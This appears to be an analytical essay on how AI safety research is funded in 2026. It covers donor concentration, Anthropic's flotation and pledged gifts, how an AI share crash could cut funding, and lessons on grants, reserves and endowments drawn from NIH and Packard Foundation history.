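The foundation also makes grants much faster than it used to. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigates it.

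Coefficient Giving is in a hurry for two main reasons. It thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants research groups to be big enough to use their money well. Expanding the groups before those donors arrive is a gamble on the groups' behalf. If the donors don't come, the groups will have hired staff and rented computing power on a scale that perhaps only Coefficient Giving can afford to maintain.

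### The other donors

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become the most important new donor. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Only part of this will go to safety research. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four initial areas for its programme on the risks of AI: engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

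The OpenAI Foundation says its money for model safety is meant to support independent testing, better industry standards and basic research. But in August 2026 it was still advertising for someone to help decide what to fund (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*). Its grantees may also face a conflict of interest, because a test that delayed an OpenAI product could reduce the wealth that paid for the test.

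The table gives estimates of what nine donors will give to AI safety in 2026. They come mostly from the donors' own announcements, and several are little better than guesses.

| Donor | Estimate for 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | Mostly wealthy donors whom it advises |
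| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests in companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Lightcone Commons | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and his wife Wendy |
| Manifund | $6 million | Various donors |
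| BlueDot Impact | $4 million | Partly Coefficient Giving |
| **Total** | **$1,780 million** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 56 per cent of the total. Economists measure concentration more fully by squaring each donor's share and adding up the results. A single donor that gave everything would score 1, and ten equal donors would score 0.1. The score for these nine is:

0.56² + 0.20² + 0.14² + 0.06² + … ≈ 0.38

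Two or three donors of equal size would produce about the same score. DARPA once had a comparable hold over American AI research.

Funding was even more concentrated in 2025, when the same calculation gives Coefficient Giving about 71 per cent of the total and a score of about 0.53. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). These figures suggest that AI safety is becoming less reliant on a single funder.

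But the improvement depends heavily on the two least certain estimates. Longview's is based on the second half of 2026 matching a very strong first half. The OpenAI Foundation's is an informed guess at how much of its $1 billion will go to AI safety. If none did, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 65 per cent and the score to 0.48. The table also counts some money twice, since Coefficient Giving has given to BlueDot, and Moskovitz's money appears under both Coefficient Giving and Lightcone Commons. This matters less because the funds involved are small.

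Having more donors also protects safety research less if their fortunes fall together. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in October (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). The field became less dependent on one donor when the foundation arrived, but more of its funding now depends on AI companies.

It is unclear how far Coefficient Giving shares this exposure. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which is spending heavily on AI. He and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the couple moved that stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The money may still go to charity, but outsiders can't tell how much there is or whether any will go to safety research.

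### Governments and AI companies

Government money has no such direct link to share prices. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the number of years this covers, so the sum can't be compared properly with the donors' annual figures. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, depends on the federal budget. Politicians can still withdraw government support for their own reasons, as British ministers did after Alvey.

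Even some public programmes rely partly on AI companies. The same British package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models.

Spending inside the companies may be very large, but the two best-known developers disclose little about it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in its own safety research, but the only figure it gives is for an outside gift of $7.5 million to the British institute's Alignment Project. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value, but it gives no budget for the research.

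Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If it had spent 2 per cent of that on safety research, a share chosen only for illustration, the total would have been $326 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. Anthropic's actual spending could be several times higher or lower.

These salaries depend more directly on a company's income and cash than on its share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it went public and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It could therefore pay its safety staff through a long slump. But it had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so in a slump the same cash would have to cover both safety research and these much larger purchases.

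### Anthropic's flotation and the promised gifts

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, its staff and the company itself had already promised to give away a great deal of stock. These promises fall into three groups, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes:

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | Value if the price halved | When the shares can move |
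|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $35 billion | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $66 billion | About $33 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | $56 billion | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the next addition could come at around $124.50 a share. A rise in the share price therefore increases the value of the fund's existing shares and may also bring it more, while a fall only reduces the value of the shares it has.

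The employee scheme multiplies gifts in a similar way. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. If a longer-serving employee pledges 100 shares, charities get 400, worth $33,200 at the offer price, or $16,600 if the price halves. Matching makes the gift much larger but doesn't protect it from a fall in the share price. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the scheme also costs shareholders money. They might press for less generous terms if their own holdings lost value.

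The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain of the three. The founders together own about 1.69 billion shares. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued 80 per cent of these shares at $79 billion, using the price from the company's latest private funding round. Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

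None of this money is certain to go to safety research. Anthropic suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might help workers who lose out to AI, and it intends to keep its own safety research inside the company. Global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for gifts from employees. But even a small share would change the field. One per cent of the fund and the employee scheme would be about $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for all of 2026.

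The timing adds to the risk, because most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the flotation to sell. The restriction could last until about 17 May 2027, or end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before the spring. Until then they can't swap the shares for safer investments, so a fall in the price over the winter would reduce what they can give. The FTX Future Fund's promises also depended on the fortunes of a single company.

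Some money will take even longer to reach researchers. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give shares now and choose the charities later. The law does not set a minimum annual payout for these funds, so a gift made in 2027 could stay in one for years.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares had already fallen sharply before Anthropic's flotation. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US index, fell 5.5 per cent and closed 11.9 per cent below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia lost 17.3 and 9.3 per cent that day, and that CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, lost 9.8 per cent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost only 2 to 4 per cent.

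The fall had several causes. Investors doubted whether the industry's enormous spending would pay off, and American voters had just rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. A scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added to that company's troubles. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reports that by mid-November Nvidia's shares had lost nearly a quarter of their value in about two weeks, and that Anthropic's projected valuation was about $600 billion lower than investors had imagined a few months before.

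The promised gifts lost value as these expectations fell. When Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October, Olson calculated that it would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. At the offer price, the fund was worth about $70 billion. The shares then opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, the third day of trading. Each $1 fall in the share price reduces the combined value of the fund and the employee scheme by about $1.6 billion, so this drop reduced it by about $39 billion.

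AI shares don't always move together, which gives donors some protection. On 23 November, after Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6 per cent while Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4 per cent. Meta's relatively mild loss on 5 November suggests that a fortune made at Facebook may lose less value in a downturn than one in a young AI company. The autumn fall was small compared with Coefficient Giving's losses in 2022.

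### What a 50 per cent fall could do to funding

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how a larger fall would affect safety research:

Income after the fall = the sum, over all donors, of grant × (1 − share tied to AI equity × price fall)

The "share tied to AI equity" is the part of a donor's giving that rises and falls with the value of AI stocks. No donor publishes this number, so the example below uses assumed figures. It also assumes that AI stocks lose half their value and don't recover, that donors cut their giving in proportion to their losses, and that the 2026 estimates represent a normal year's spending.

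| Donor | Giving before | Assumed share tied to AI equity | Giving after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 40% | $800 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 50% | $263 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 100% | $125 million |
| The other six donors | $180 million | 30% | $153 million |
| **Total** | **$1,780 million** | | **$1,341 million** |

For Coefficient Giving, for instance, the calculation is 1,000 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 800. The whole field loses about $440 million a year, or 25 per cent. Because Coefficient Giving is so large, the result depends mostly on how much of its giving is assumed to be tied to AI shares. The total would fall by 16 per cent if only 10 per cent of its giving were tied to them, and by 36 per cent if 80 per cent were.

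Multi-year grants would delay the loss. Suppose donors honour all the grants they have already promised, and these cover half the money due in the first year after the fall, a quarter in the second and none in the third. If only the rest is at risk, the field would lose about $220 million in the first year, $330 million in the second and the full $440 million in the third.

Donors might not wait that long. If they cut their total spending by $440 million at once but still honoured their promises, the whole cut would fall on the half of the first year's money not already promised. New grants and renewals would drop by about 49 per cent. Established groups would hardly notice at first, but funding would nearly collapse for new groups and those whose grants were about to end. New applicants to Alvey had a similar problem in 1986.

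The formula probably exaggerates how much rich donors would need to cut. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of the value of its stake, so the foundation could maintain its grants even if the stake lost half its value, provided it had enough cash or could sell some shares. After its losses in 2022, Coefficient Giving expected to maintain or increase its spending.

The formula also leaves out money that donors have not started to give. Anthropic's employees may give very little to safety research before spring 2027, so a fall in their wealth during the winter would barely change the total. But a group that had hired staff in the hope of those gifts would still have to find other money for their salaries.

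The delay could also make many grants end at an awkward time. Redwood's two-year grant probably runs out in 2028 and Epoch's three-year grant in 2029. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026, so several of the largest groups may need to renew their funding within a year or two of each other. If AI shares fell in 2027 and stayed low, these groups might not feel the full effect until their grants ended, when their payrolls would be much bigger than before the boom.

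## What an AI crash would mean for safety work

An "AI crash" can mean that investors lose money while AI keeps improving, that AI stops improving, or that voters and politicians turn against it. One of these can lead to another, but each would affect safety research differently.

| Event | Money for safety research | Need for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall while AI keeps improving | Falls, because donors lose wealth and companies cut costs | As great as before |
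| AI progress stalls | Falls further, because donors also lose their reason to hurry | Less urgent, though people still use the existing systems |
| The public and politicians turn against AI | Falls if they dismiss AI as hype, but may rise if they fear it | Depends on whether new laws slow development |

### Falling shares and improving AI

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a fall in AI shares could hurt safety research by reducing donors' wealth just as the public turned against "alarmist" safety advocates. *What happens if we have another AI winter* repeats his argument. The point about donors is stronger now, because much of the money researchers hope for depends on the value of a few AI companies.

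Todd also saw a partial consolation, since a crash would probably come with slower AI progress, which would leave more time to make AI safe. But share prices can fall without progress slowing. Nvidia's shares lost about 60 per cent of their value at one point in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. That winter, safety donors had less money when more was needed.

The market fall of November 2026 also had little to do with the technology. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) attributes it to higher interest rates, which make borrowing for data centres more expensive, to the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress, and to the scandal at Nvidia. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, calls the fall a verdict on how companies finance AI. Nvidia's shares lost 23 per cent in the week the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than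 double the figure a year earlier.

In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, explains why AI share prices may not follow AI progress. He points out that nobody can invest in "AI being a big deal", only in chipmakers, data centres and software companies, and some of these bets conflict. Some investors are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, others that every country will want its own data centres, so at least one group will lose money even if AI transforms the economy. Investors who strongly believe in AI can lose money too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher known for forecasting very fast progress, ran a hedge fund that sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel after losses in a downturn, according to IBTimes UK's *Citadel Acquires Bulk of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Stock Portfolio*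 (2026).

Leicht expects the leading developers to keep going through a crash, because they have already secured most of the money for the next few years of computing power. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, instead expects the big technology companies to halt construction, dismiss staff and pause research spending. Both could be right if companies protect their next model and cut work that brings in no revenue. Safety teams would then be at risk while the systems they study kept improving. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that struggling companies will seek more defence contracts. That would increase the need for testing in a field where realistic tests are very hard to run, as critics of Strategic Computing argued in 1985.

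Cheaper computing could offset some of the lost funding. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a slump would leave too many data centres for the demand, so prices would drop. Suppose a safety group spends $6 million a year on staff and $4 million on computing, then loses a quarter of its income, leaving $7.5 million. If the price of computing halves, the same work costs $8 million, so the group is short by $0.5 million instead of $2.5 million. A group that spends nearly everything on salaries would save almost nothing. Everyone else could buy the cheaper computing too, including researchers who wanted to try new and less well understood designs.

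### A stall in AI progress

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* considers a deeper failure, in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are not on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The essay treats a bubble as evidence of this failure, on the grounds that if LLMs were a quick route to AGI, the companies' huge investments would pay off.

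This inference is weak because, as the same essay points out, free models are only months behind the best ones. Competition may therefore keep prices low however useful the technology becomes, in which case the investments could fail even if the models did lead to AGI. The essay's other evidence is out of date. It described progress outside coding as slow, and Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but AI has advanced quickly since then. One commenter had objected that OpenAI's revenue had grown about three and a half times in a year and Anthropic's about nine times, and those figures were a better guide to 2026.

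A stall is still worth considering because it would probably cut safety funding the most. If AI that transforms society seemed far off, Coefficient Giving would lose a main reason for its current haste and might also have less money. According to the essay, funders and journalists would move on, and talented young people would find the field embarrassing.

Todd's consolation is most plausible in this case, because slower progress would give researchers more time, though only those who stayed in the field could use it. A stall can end with little warning when a different method starts to work, as neural networks did long after the Fifth Generation project's planners had passed over them. A safety field that had shrunk during a long stall might have to rebuild after progress had resumed.

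The essay recommends showing that harms from today's systems, such as chatbots that manipulate people and recommendation programs that exploit their weaknesses, are small versions of the alignment problem. By this reasoning, work on systems already in use would keep its value after a crash, as would ideas that apply to any capable AI. Detailed plans for controlling a model that is never built would lose the most value. The 1980s offer some support for this, since much of XPLAIN's method did not carry over to neural networks, while shared evaluation spread well beyond speech research.

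The essay also recommends that alignment researchers work more closely with people in AI ethics, who study present harms such as unfair decisions. This might help the field keep its funding, but the essay concedes that solutions to present harms may not work on much more capable systems. If the field depended on this alliance, it could survive a stall and still neglect the problem that most worried its founders.

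### A political turn against AI

Leicht thinks AI policy is more exposed to a crash than AI itself. Many experts won politicians' trust by predicting faster progress than others expected. If politicians decide that a bubble has burst, they may conclude that these experts were wrong, regardless of how the technology is progressing. He expects that this would discredit safety advocates, policies against catastrophic risks, and policies that promote AI. Populists who want a crackdown on technology companies would gain.

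In 2026, however, politicians turned against AI before the biggest share falls, and for different reasons. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) reports that by August the backlash against data centres had turned members of both parties into AI sceptics. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September. In an October poll, most American voters said the government was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. These people were worried about what AI was doing or might do, which is almost the opposite of thinking it was hype.

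The November price falls do not seem to have changed this. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats were still arguing that AI's rapid growth required action. So Leicht's fear has not come true so far, but a month of falling prices is a much easier test than two years of bankruptcies would be.

Safety warnings already had a credibility problem. In September several AI executives called for slower development on safety grounds, and AI shares fell the following Monday. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the real reason for the executives' call might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. This suspicion could also hurt independent researchers if the public can't distinguish them from the companies.

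Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, sees a crash as an opportunity. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, he argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist binding limits, and that journalists and the public would turn on them. He agrees with Leicht that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI. He therefore wants a broad coalition of groups with their own complaints, including artists, privacy campaigners and environmentalists, and is willing to consider civil disobedience. Leicht, by contrast, advises people who had relied on forecasts of fast progress to keep quiet until the debate recovers, and in 2025 he published an essay called *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*.

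Ellen's plan assumes that a crash would weaken the companies that matter most. Commenters replied that Google has plenty of money, that a richer company could buy a failing one, and that people would keep using AI. The largest companies might also get government help. In the AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman accidentally admit that the AI bubble is here*, co-director Amba Kak says the American government is almost committing to support the market "no matter what".

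Even if a crash made Congress act, it might not act on safety. Ramzanali warns that lawmakers rush after a crisis and shelve reforms that need time to prepare. His proposals are mainly about debt, fraud, workers and market power, and only one of his eight headings concerns research. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for reforms to protect families, workers and small businesses. These are natural priorities after a financial crash, but none of them would necessarily fund the testing of AI systems.

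Leicht's advice has a practical flaw. A commentator can stay silent for two years, but a research group has to ask for money when its grant ends. It could follow the example of IKBS and describe its work differently, perhaps as security or reliability. The new description would have to be accurate to be honest, and over time it could change what the researchers study.

### Whether public worry would pay for research

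Public worry could increase demand for safety research even as private investment fell. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports plans to require testing of leading models by independent experts and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. In October, senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers had not intended. Requiring independent tests would give evaluators paying customers, much as Defence Standard 00-55 did for specialists in formal methods.

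Such a law is unlikely to pass while President Trump opposes mandatory rules. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, although Democrats could attach the rules to a must-pass bill. The investment bank analyst Ed Mills thinks a crisis could create enough support. An accident involving AI might therefore increase safety budgets more than a recovery in share prices would.

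Safety advocates may also turn down money to avoid a bad compromise. In mid-2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have funded and strengthened CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI. Leicht's *The Flood* reports that prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and that one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but doubted it would have passed anyway. The groups had reason to hold out, because they expected a better offer as public concern grew and their allies, including unions and child safety campaigners, would not have accepted the exchange. The kind of alliance Ellen wants could face the same difficulty, because its members agree on restraining companies but not on paying for research.

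New laws would probably help evaluation more than alignment. A company that must pass an independent test has to pay somebody to run it, but it doesn't have to fund basic research on why models misbehave, which may take years to produce anything a regulator can use. If donors withdrew at the same time, a political backlash could leave the field with more people testing models and fewer working on how to fix the problems found.

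### Where the 1980s analogy breaks

Governments funded the three programmes of the 1980s, which fell short of their founders' main promises. AI in 2026 is mostly privately funded, has large revenues and more than a billion users, and is still improving. Investors could still lose heavily if they have paid too much for a technology that works.

Croucher offers a closer comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Companies spent heavily on networks and many went bankrupt, but demand eventually grew enough to use what they had built. Internet shares crashed around the same time. Ramzanali notes that the Nasdaq lost about 80 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and took fifteen years to regain its peak. People went on using the internet, but an employee who had pledged shares to charity in early 2000 would have had far less to give for a long time.

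Revenue also protects only part of the safety field. It could support Anthropic's own researchers through a slump, but not independent groups waiting for donations of the company's shares. The 1980s programmes were safer in one respect, because their budgets did not depend on a market. ICOT's budget grew for several years after the Lisp machine companies failed.

However, a working technology is not enough to protect the research around it. In the 1980s funders cut useful work as well as disappointing work. British ministers cut support for collaborative research despite Alvey's technical success, and DARPA reduced basic AI research along with the failed expert-system tools. Even within parallel computing, Stephen Squires spared the prototype machines in 1986 by cutting work on predicting their performance. An AI company short of cash would face a similar choice between training its next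 model and paying people to study what that model might do.

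## Protections against a funding gap, and the evidence for them

The best measurements of what a funding gap does to research come from American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports many laboratories through the R01, a renewable grant that lasts four or five years. Sometimes the NIH approves a renewal but pays late, for instance because Congress has not yet passed a budget. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) used monthly grant accounts from 31 universities to compare laboratories that waited more than 30 days for their renewal money with those that got it on time.

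Among laboratories with only one R01, those that had to wait for renewal spent 52 per cent less over sixteen months than those that did not, and 96 per cent less in the worst month. The laboratories that waited were all eventually renewed, and their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university accounts to tax and earnings records. In single-grant laboratories, a late renewal raised the share of staff no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. About half of these extra departures appear to be permanent. Staff whose funding was interrupted also earned about 20 per cent less than their peers.

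Laboratories with two or more R01s kept their spending steady, and Tham and colleagues found no effect on the jobs of staff in those laboratories. They found no effect on faculty members' jobs in any laboratory.

The delays were not random, and the NIH may have been quicker to renew the laboratories it thought best. That is a bigger problem for measuring scientific output than for measuring spending, and Tham's estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether output fell. The figures probably understate the danger to an independent safety group, because these gaps were short and the laboratories had university support.

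### The doubling of the NIH budget

A field can also suffer when its funding merely stops growing. The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, and then Congress and the Bush administration roughly froze it. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, explain the damage with a model economists normally use for investment in factories.

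Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent of them leave each year. It needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size, and 250 to grow by 20 per cent in one year. If it then stays at 1,200 people, it needs only 60 recruits the next year, so openings fall by 76 per cent although nobody has cut the field's budget. Students who started training during the boom then finish when there are far fewer openings.

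Rising research costs reduced the real value of the NIH budget by 10.9 per cent between 2003 and 2007. Between 2003 and 2006 the success rate fell from 24 to 16 per cent for new R01 proposals, and from 49 to 35 per cent for continuing projects. Researchers responded by submitting more proposals, which lowered each one's chances further. Freeman and Van Reenen concede that nobody knows how much science the country would have got without the doubling of the budget, but they think slower growth would have produced more science for the same money.

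*Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes adding a small payment to each grant, which universities would save and use to support researchers when budgets level off. Nobody had tested this idea at scale when the paper was written, but the problem it addresses is relevant to AI safety. The NIH budget took five years to double, while the largest safety donor is on track to nearly triple its commitments in one year.

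### Several independent funders

FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, had over $30 million in commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which has support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. FAR.AI argues that this mix will help it survive changes in funding. The announcement doesn't include the amount each funder gave, and five supporters offer little protection if one provides most of the money.

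In the NIH studies, laboratories with several grants came through delays unharmed because another grant was still running when one was late. Those grants all came from the NIH, so the studies support having different end dates more than they support FAR.AI's reasoning for having different donors.

Research on whether diverse income helps non-profits in general is inconclusive. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, two academics who reviewed decades of studies report that extra income sources sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes made no difference. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* reports that organisations with mixed income had steadier finances, but that size mattered more. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that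 diversification made finances worse in a sample of 11,335 emergency charities. One reason may be that each funder wants its own applications and reports. Donors may also give less to a group that already looks well funded.

A more serious problem is that donors can all get poorer at once. In the early 2000s the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, whose wealth was mostly in Hewlett-Packard shares, had to make deep cuts. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, got only 8 per cent of its $7.9 million budget from Packard. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard's Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*, it expected a shortfall of 10 to 15 per cent the following year even if its other foundations renewed every grant at the old amount. That seemed unlikely, because the market had reduced their assets too, and many of the think tank's grants were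 about to end.

### Multi-year grants with staggered end dates

Greenstein's centre might have been safer if its grants had ended in different years. Suppose a group has three grants, each worth $3 million a year. If all three end in 2028, it has to replace its whole income in one year, when funding could be scarce. If they end in 2027, 2028 and 2029, one bad year for funding threatens only a third of its income.

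Multi-year grants protect against a funding gap only if funders honour them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003) reports that the Packard Foundation honoured all of its multi-year grants after losing nearly two-thirds of its assets. It instead cut its budget for new grants from $455 million in 2001 to $200 million in 2003.

The NIH has been less reliable. It normally approves a grant for several years but pays one year at a time, and Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* notes that it has "no legal obligation" to pay for the later years. It can also stop a grant early. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,291 active grants that the NIH cancelled in early 2025, withdrawing $2.45 billion. Ginexi's *Written Testimony* (2026) to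 a congressional committee puts the number of grants terminated or suspended by April 2026 at 5,468 or more. Ginexi strongly opposes the administration's policy, but other evidence also points to serious disruption. A third of the 367 NIH grantees in a Massachusetts survey had laid off staff, according to Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*, though people who had lost money may have been keener to respond.

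A funder can make a grant harder to withdraw by paying all of it at the start, but fewer applicants get funded during the changeover. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and supports 100 projects, each costing $1 million a year for four years. If it pays annually, it starts 25 new projects each year. If it switches to full payment in advance, each new project costs $4 million immediately, while the 75 older projects still need $75 million. The remaining $25 million pays for only six new projects. The number returns to 25 over the next three years as the old projects finish.

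The NIH began such a change in 2025, when it put $2.2 billion into new grants that it paid in advance, up from $960 million, according to *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (Association of American Medical Colleges, AAMC, 2026). AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, which NIH leaders partly blamed on the new policy. The National Cancer Institute expected to fund 4 per cent of applications instead of 9 per cent, according to AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*. Congress then stopped the NIH from paying more in advance in 2026 than it had in 2025.

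A private donor with large reserves could switch to paying grants in advance without cutting new ones. Payment in advance still carries some risk, because a failed funder's administrators may ask for the money back, as FTX's did.

### Reserves and endowments

A reserve gives an organisation time to find new funders or shrink in an orderly way. Suppose a safety group spends $10 million a year, has $8 million in reserve, and sees its income drop from $10 million to $4 million. To work out its runway, divide the reserve by the annual shortfall:

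| Plan | Spending per year | Shortfall per year | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | $10 million | $6 million | 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 years, or 16 months |
| Cut spending by 25% | $7.5 million | $3.5 million | 8 ÷ 3.5 = 2.29 years, or 27 months |
| Go ahead with planned growth of 30% | $13 million | $9 million | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 years, or 11 months |

The table assumes that spending changes at once. If managers wait six months before making the 25 per cent cut, they use up $3 million, and the remaining $5 million lasts another 17 months, giving a total runway of 23 months instead of 27. Severance pay would shorten it further. To survive indefinitely on $4 million a year, the group would have to cut its spending by 60 per cent.

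The growth plan is the most dangerous because a group may have signed leases and made job offers before its income falls. With the 25 per cent cut, the group could outlast a two-year slump, though perhaps not a three-year one. DARPA's deepest cuts to AI in the late 1980s lasted two or three years.

An endowment is a much larger reserve that an organisation invests, spending only part of it each year. To avoid sudden changes in spending, universities often spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value over three years. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a fund that grows to $100 million and then loses $20 million. Its annual payout is $4.5 million for two years and then $4.3 million, so a 20 per cent loss has reduced spending by only about 4 per cent so far.

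But they found that American doctoral universities often broke their own rules after losses by paying out less than the formula allowed. A loss equal to 10 per cent of a university's budget reduced the number of tenured and tenure-track faculty by 2.9 per cent that year and by a further 6.1 per cent the next. The effect was concentrated at universities where the endowment was close to its value when the president took office, which suggests that presidents were protecting their own record. *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (2019) disputes part of this. It used data on more than 700 universities and found that payouts responded to gains and losses in the same way, with no sign of hoarding. Payouts fell after losses in both studies, so a research group that relies on an endowment could still lose funding in a crash.

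Most safety groups also cannot afford an endowment large enough to cover their spending. At a 5 per cent payout, a group that spends $10 million a year needs an endowment of $200 million.

### Selling pledged shares early

The Packard Foundation held 87 per cent of its assets in Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, a company Hewlett-Packard had spun off. David Packard, who co-founded Hewlett-Packard, had asked the trustees to keep its shares. When the technology boom ended, the foundation's assets fell from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002. It cut its grants budget by two-thirds and laid off 60 of its 160 staff. The trustees did not decide to sell half the shares until the summer of 2002, and they gave themselves until the end of 2007 to do it.

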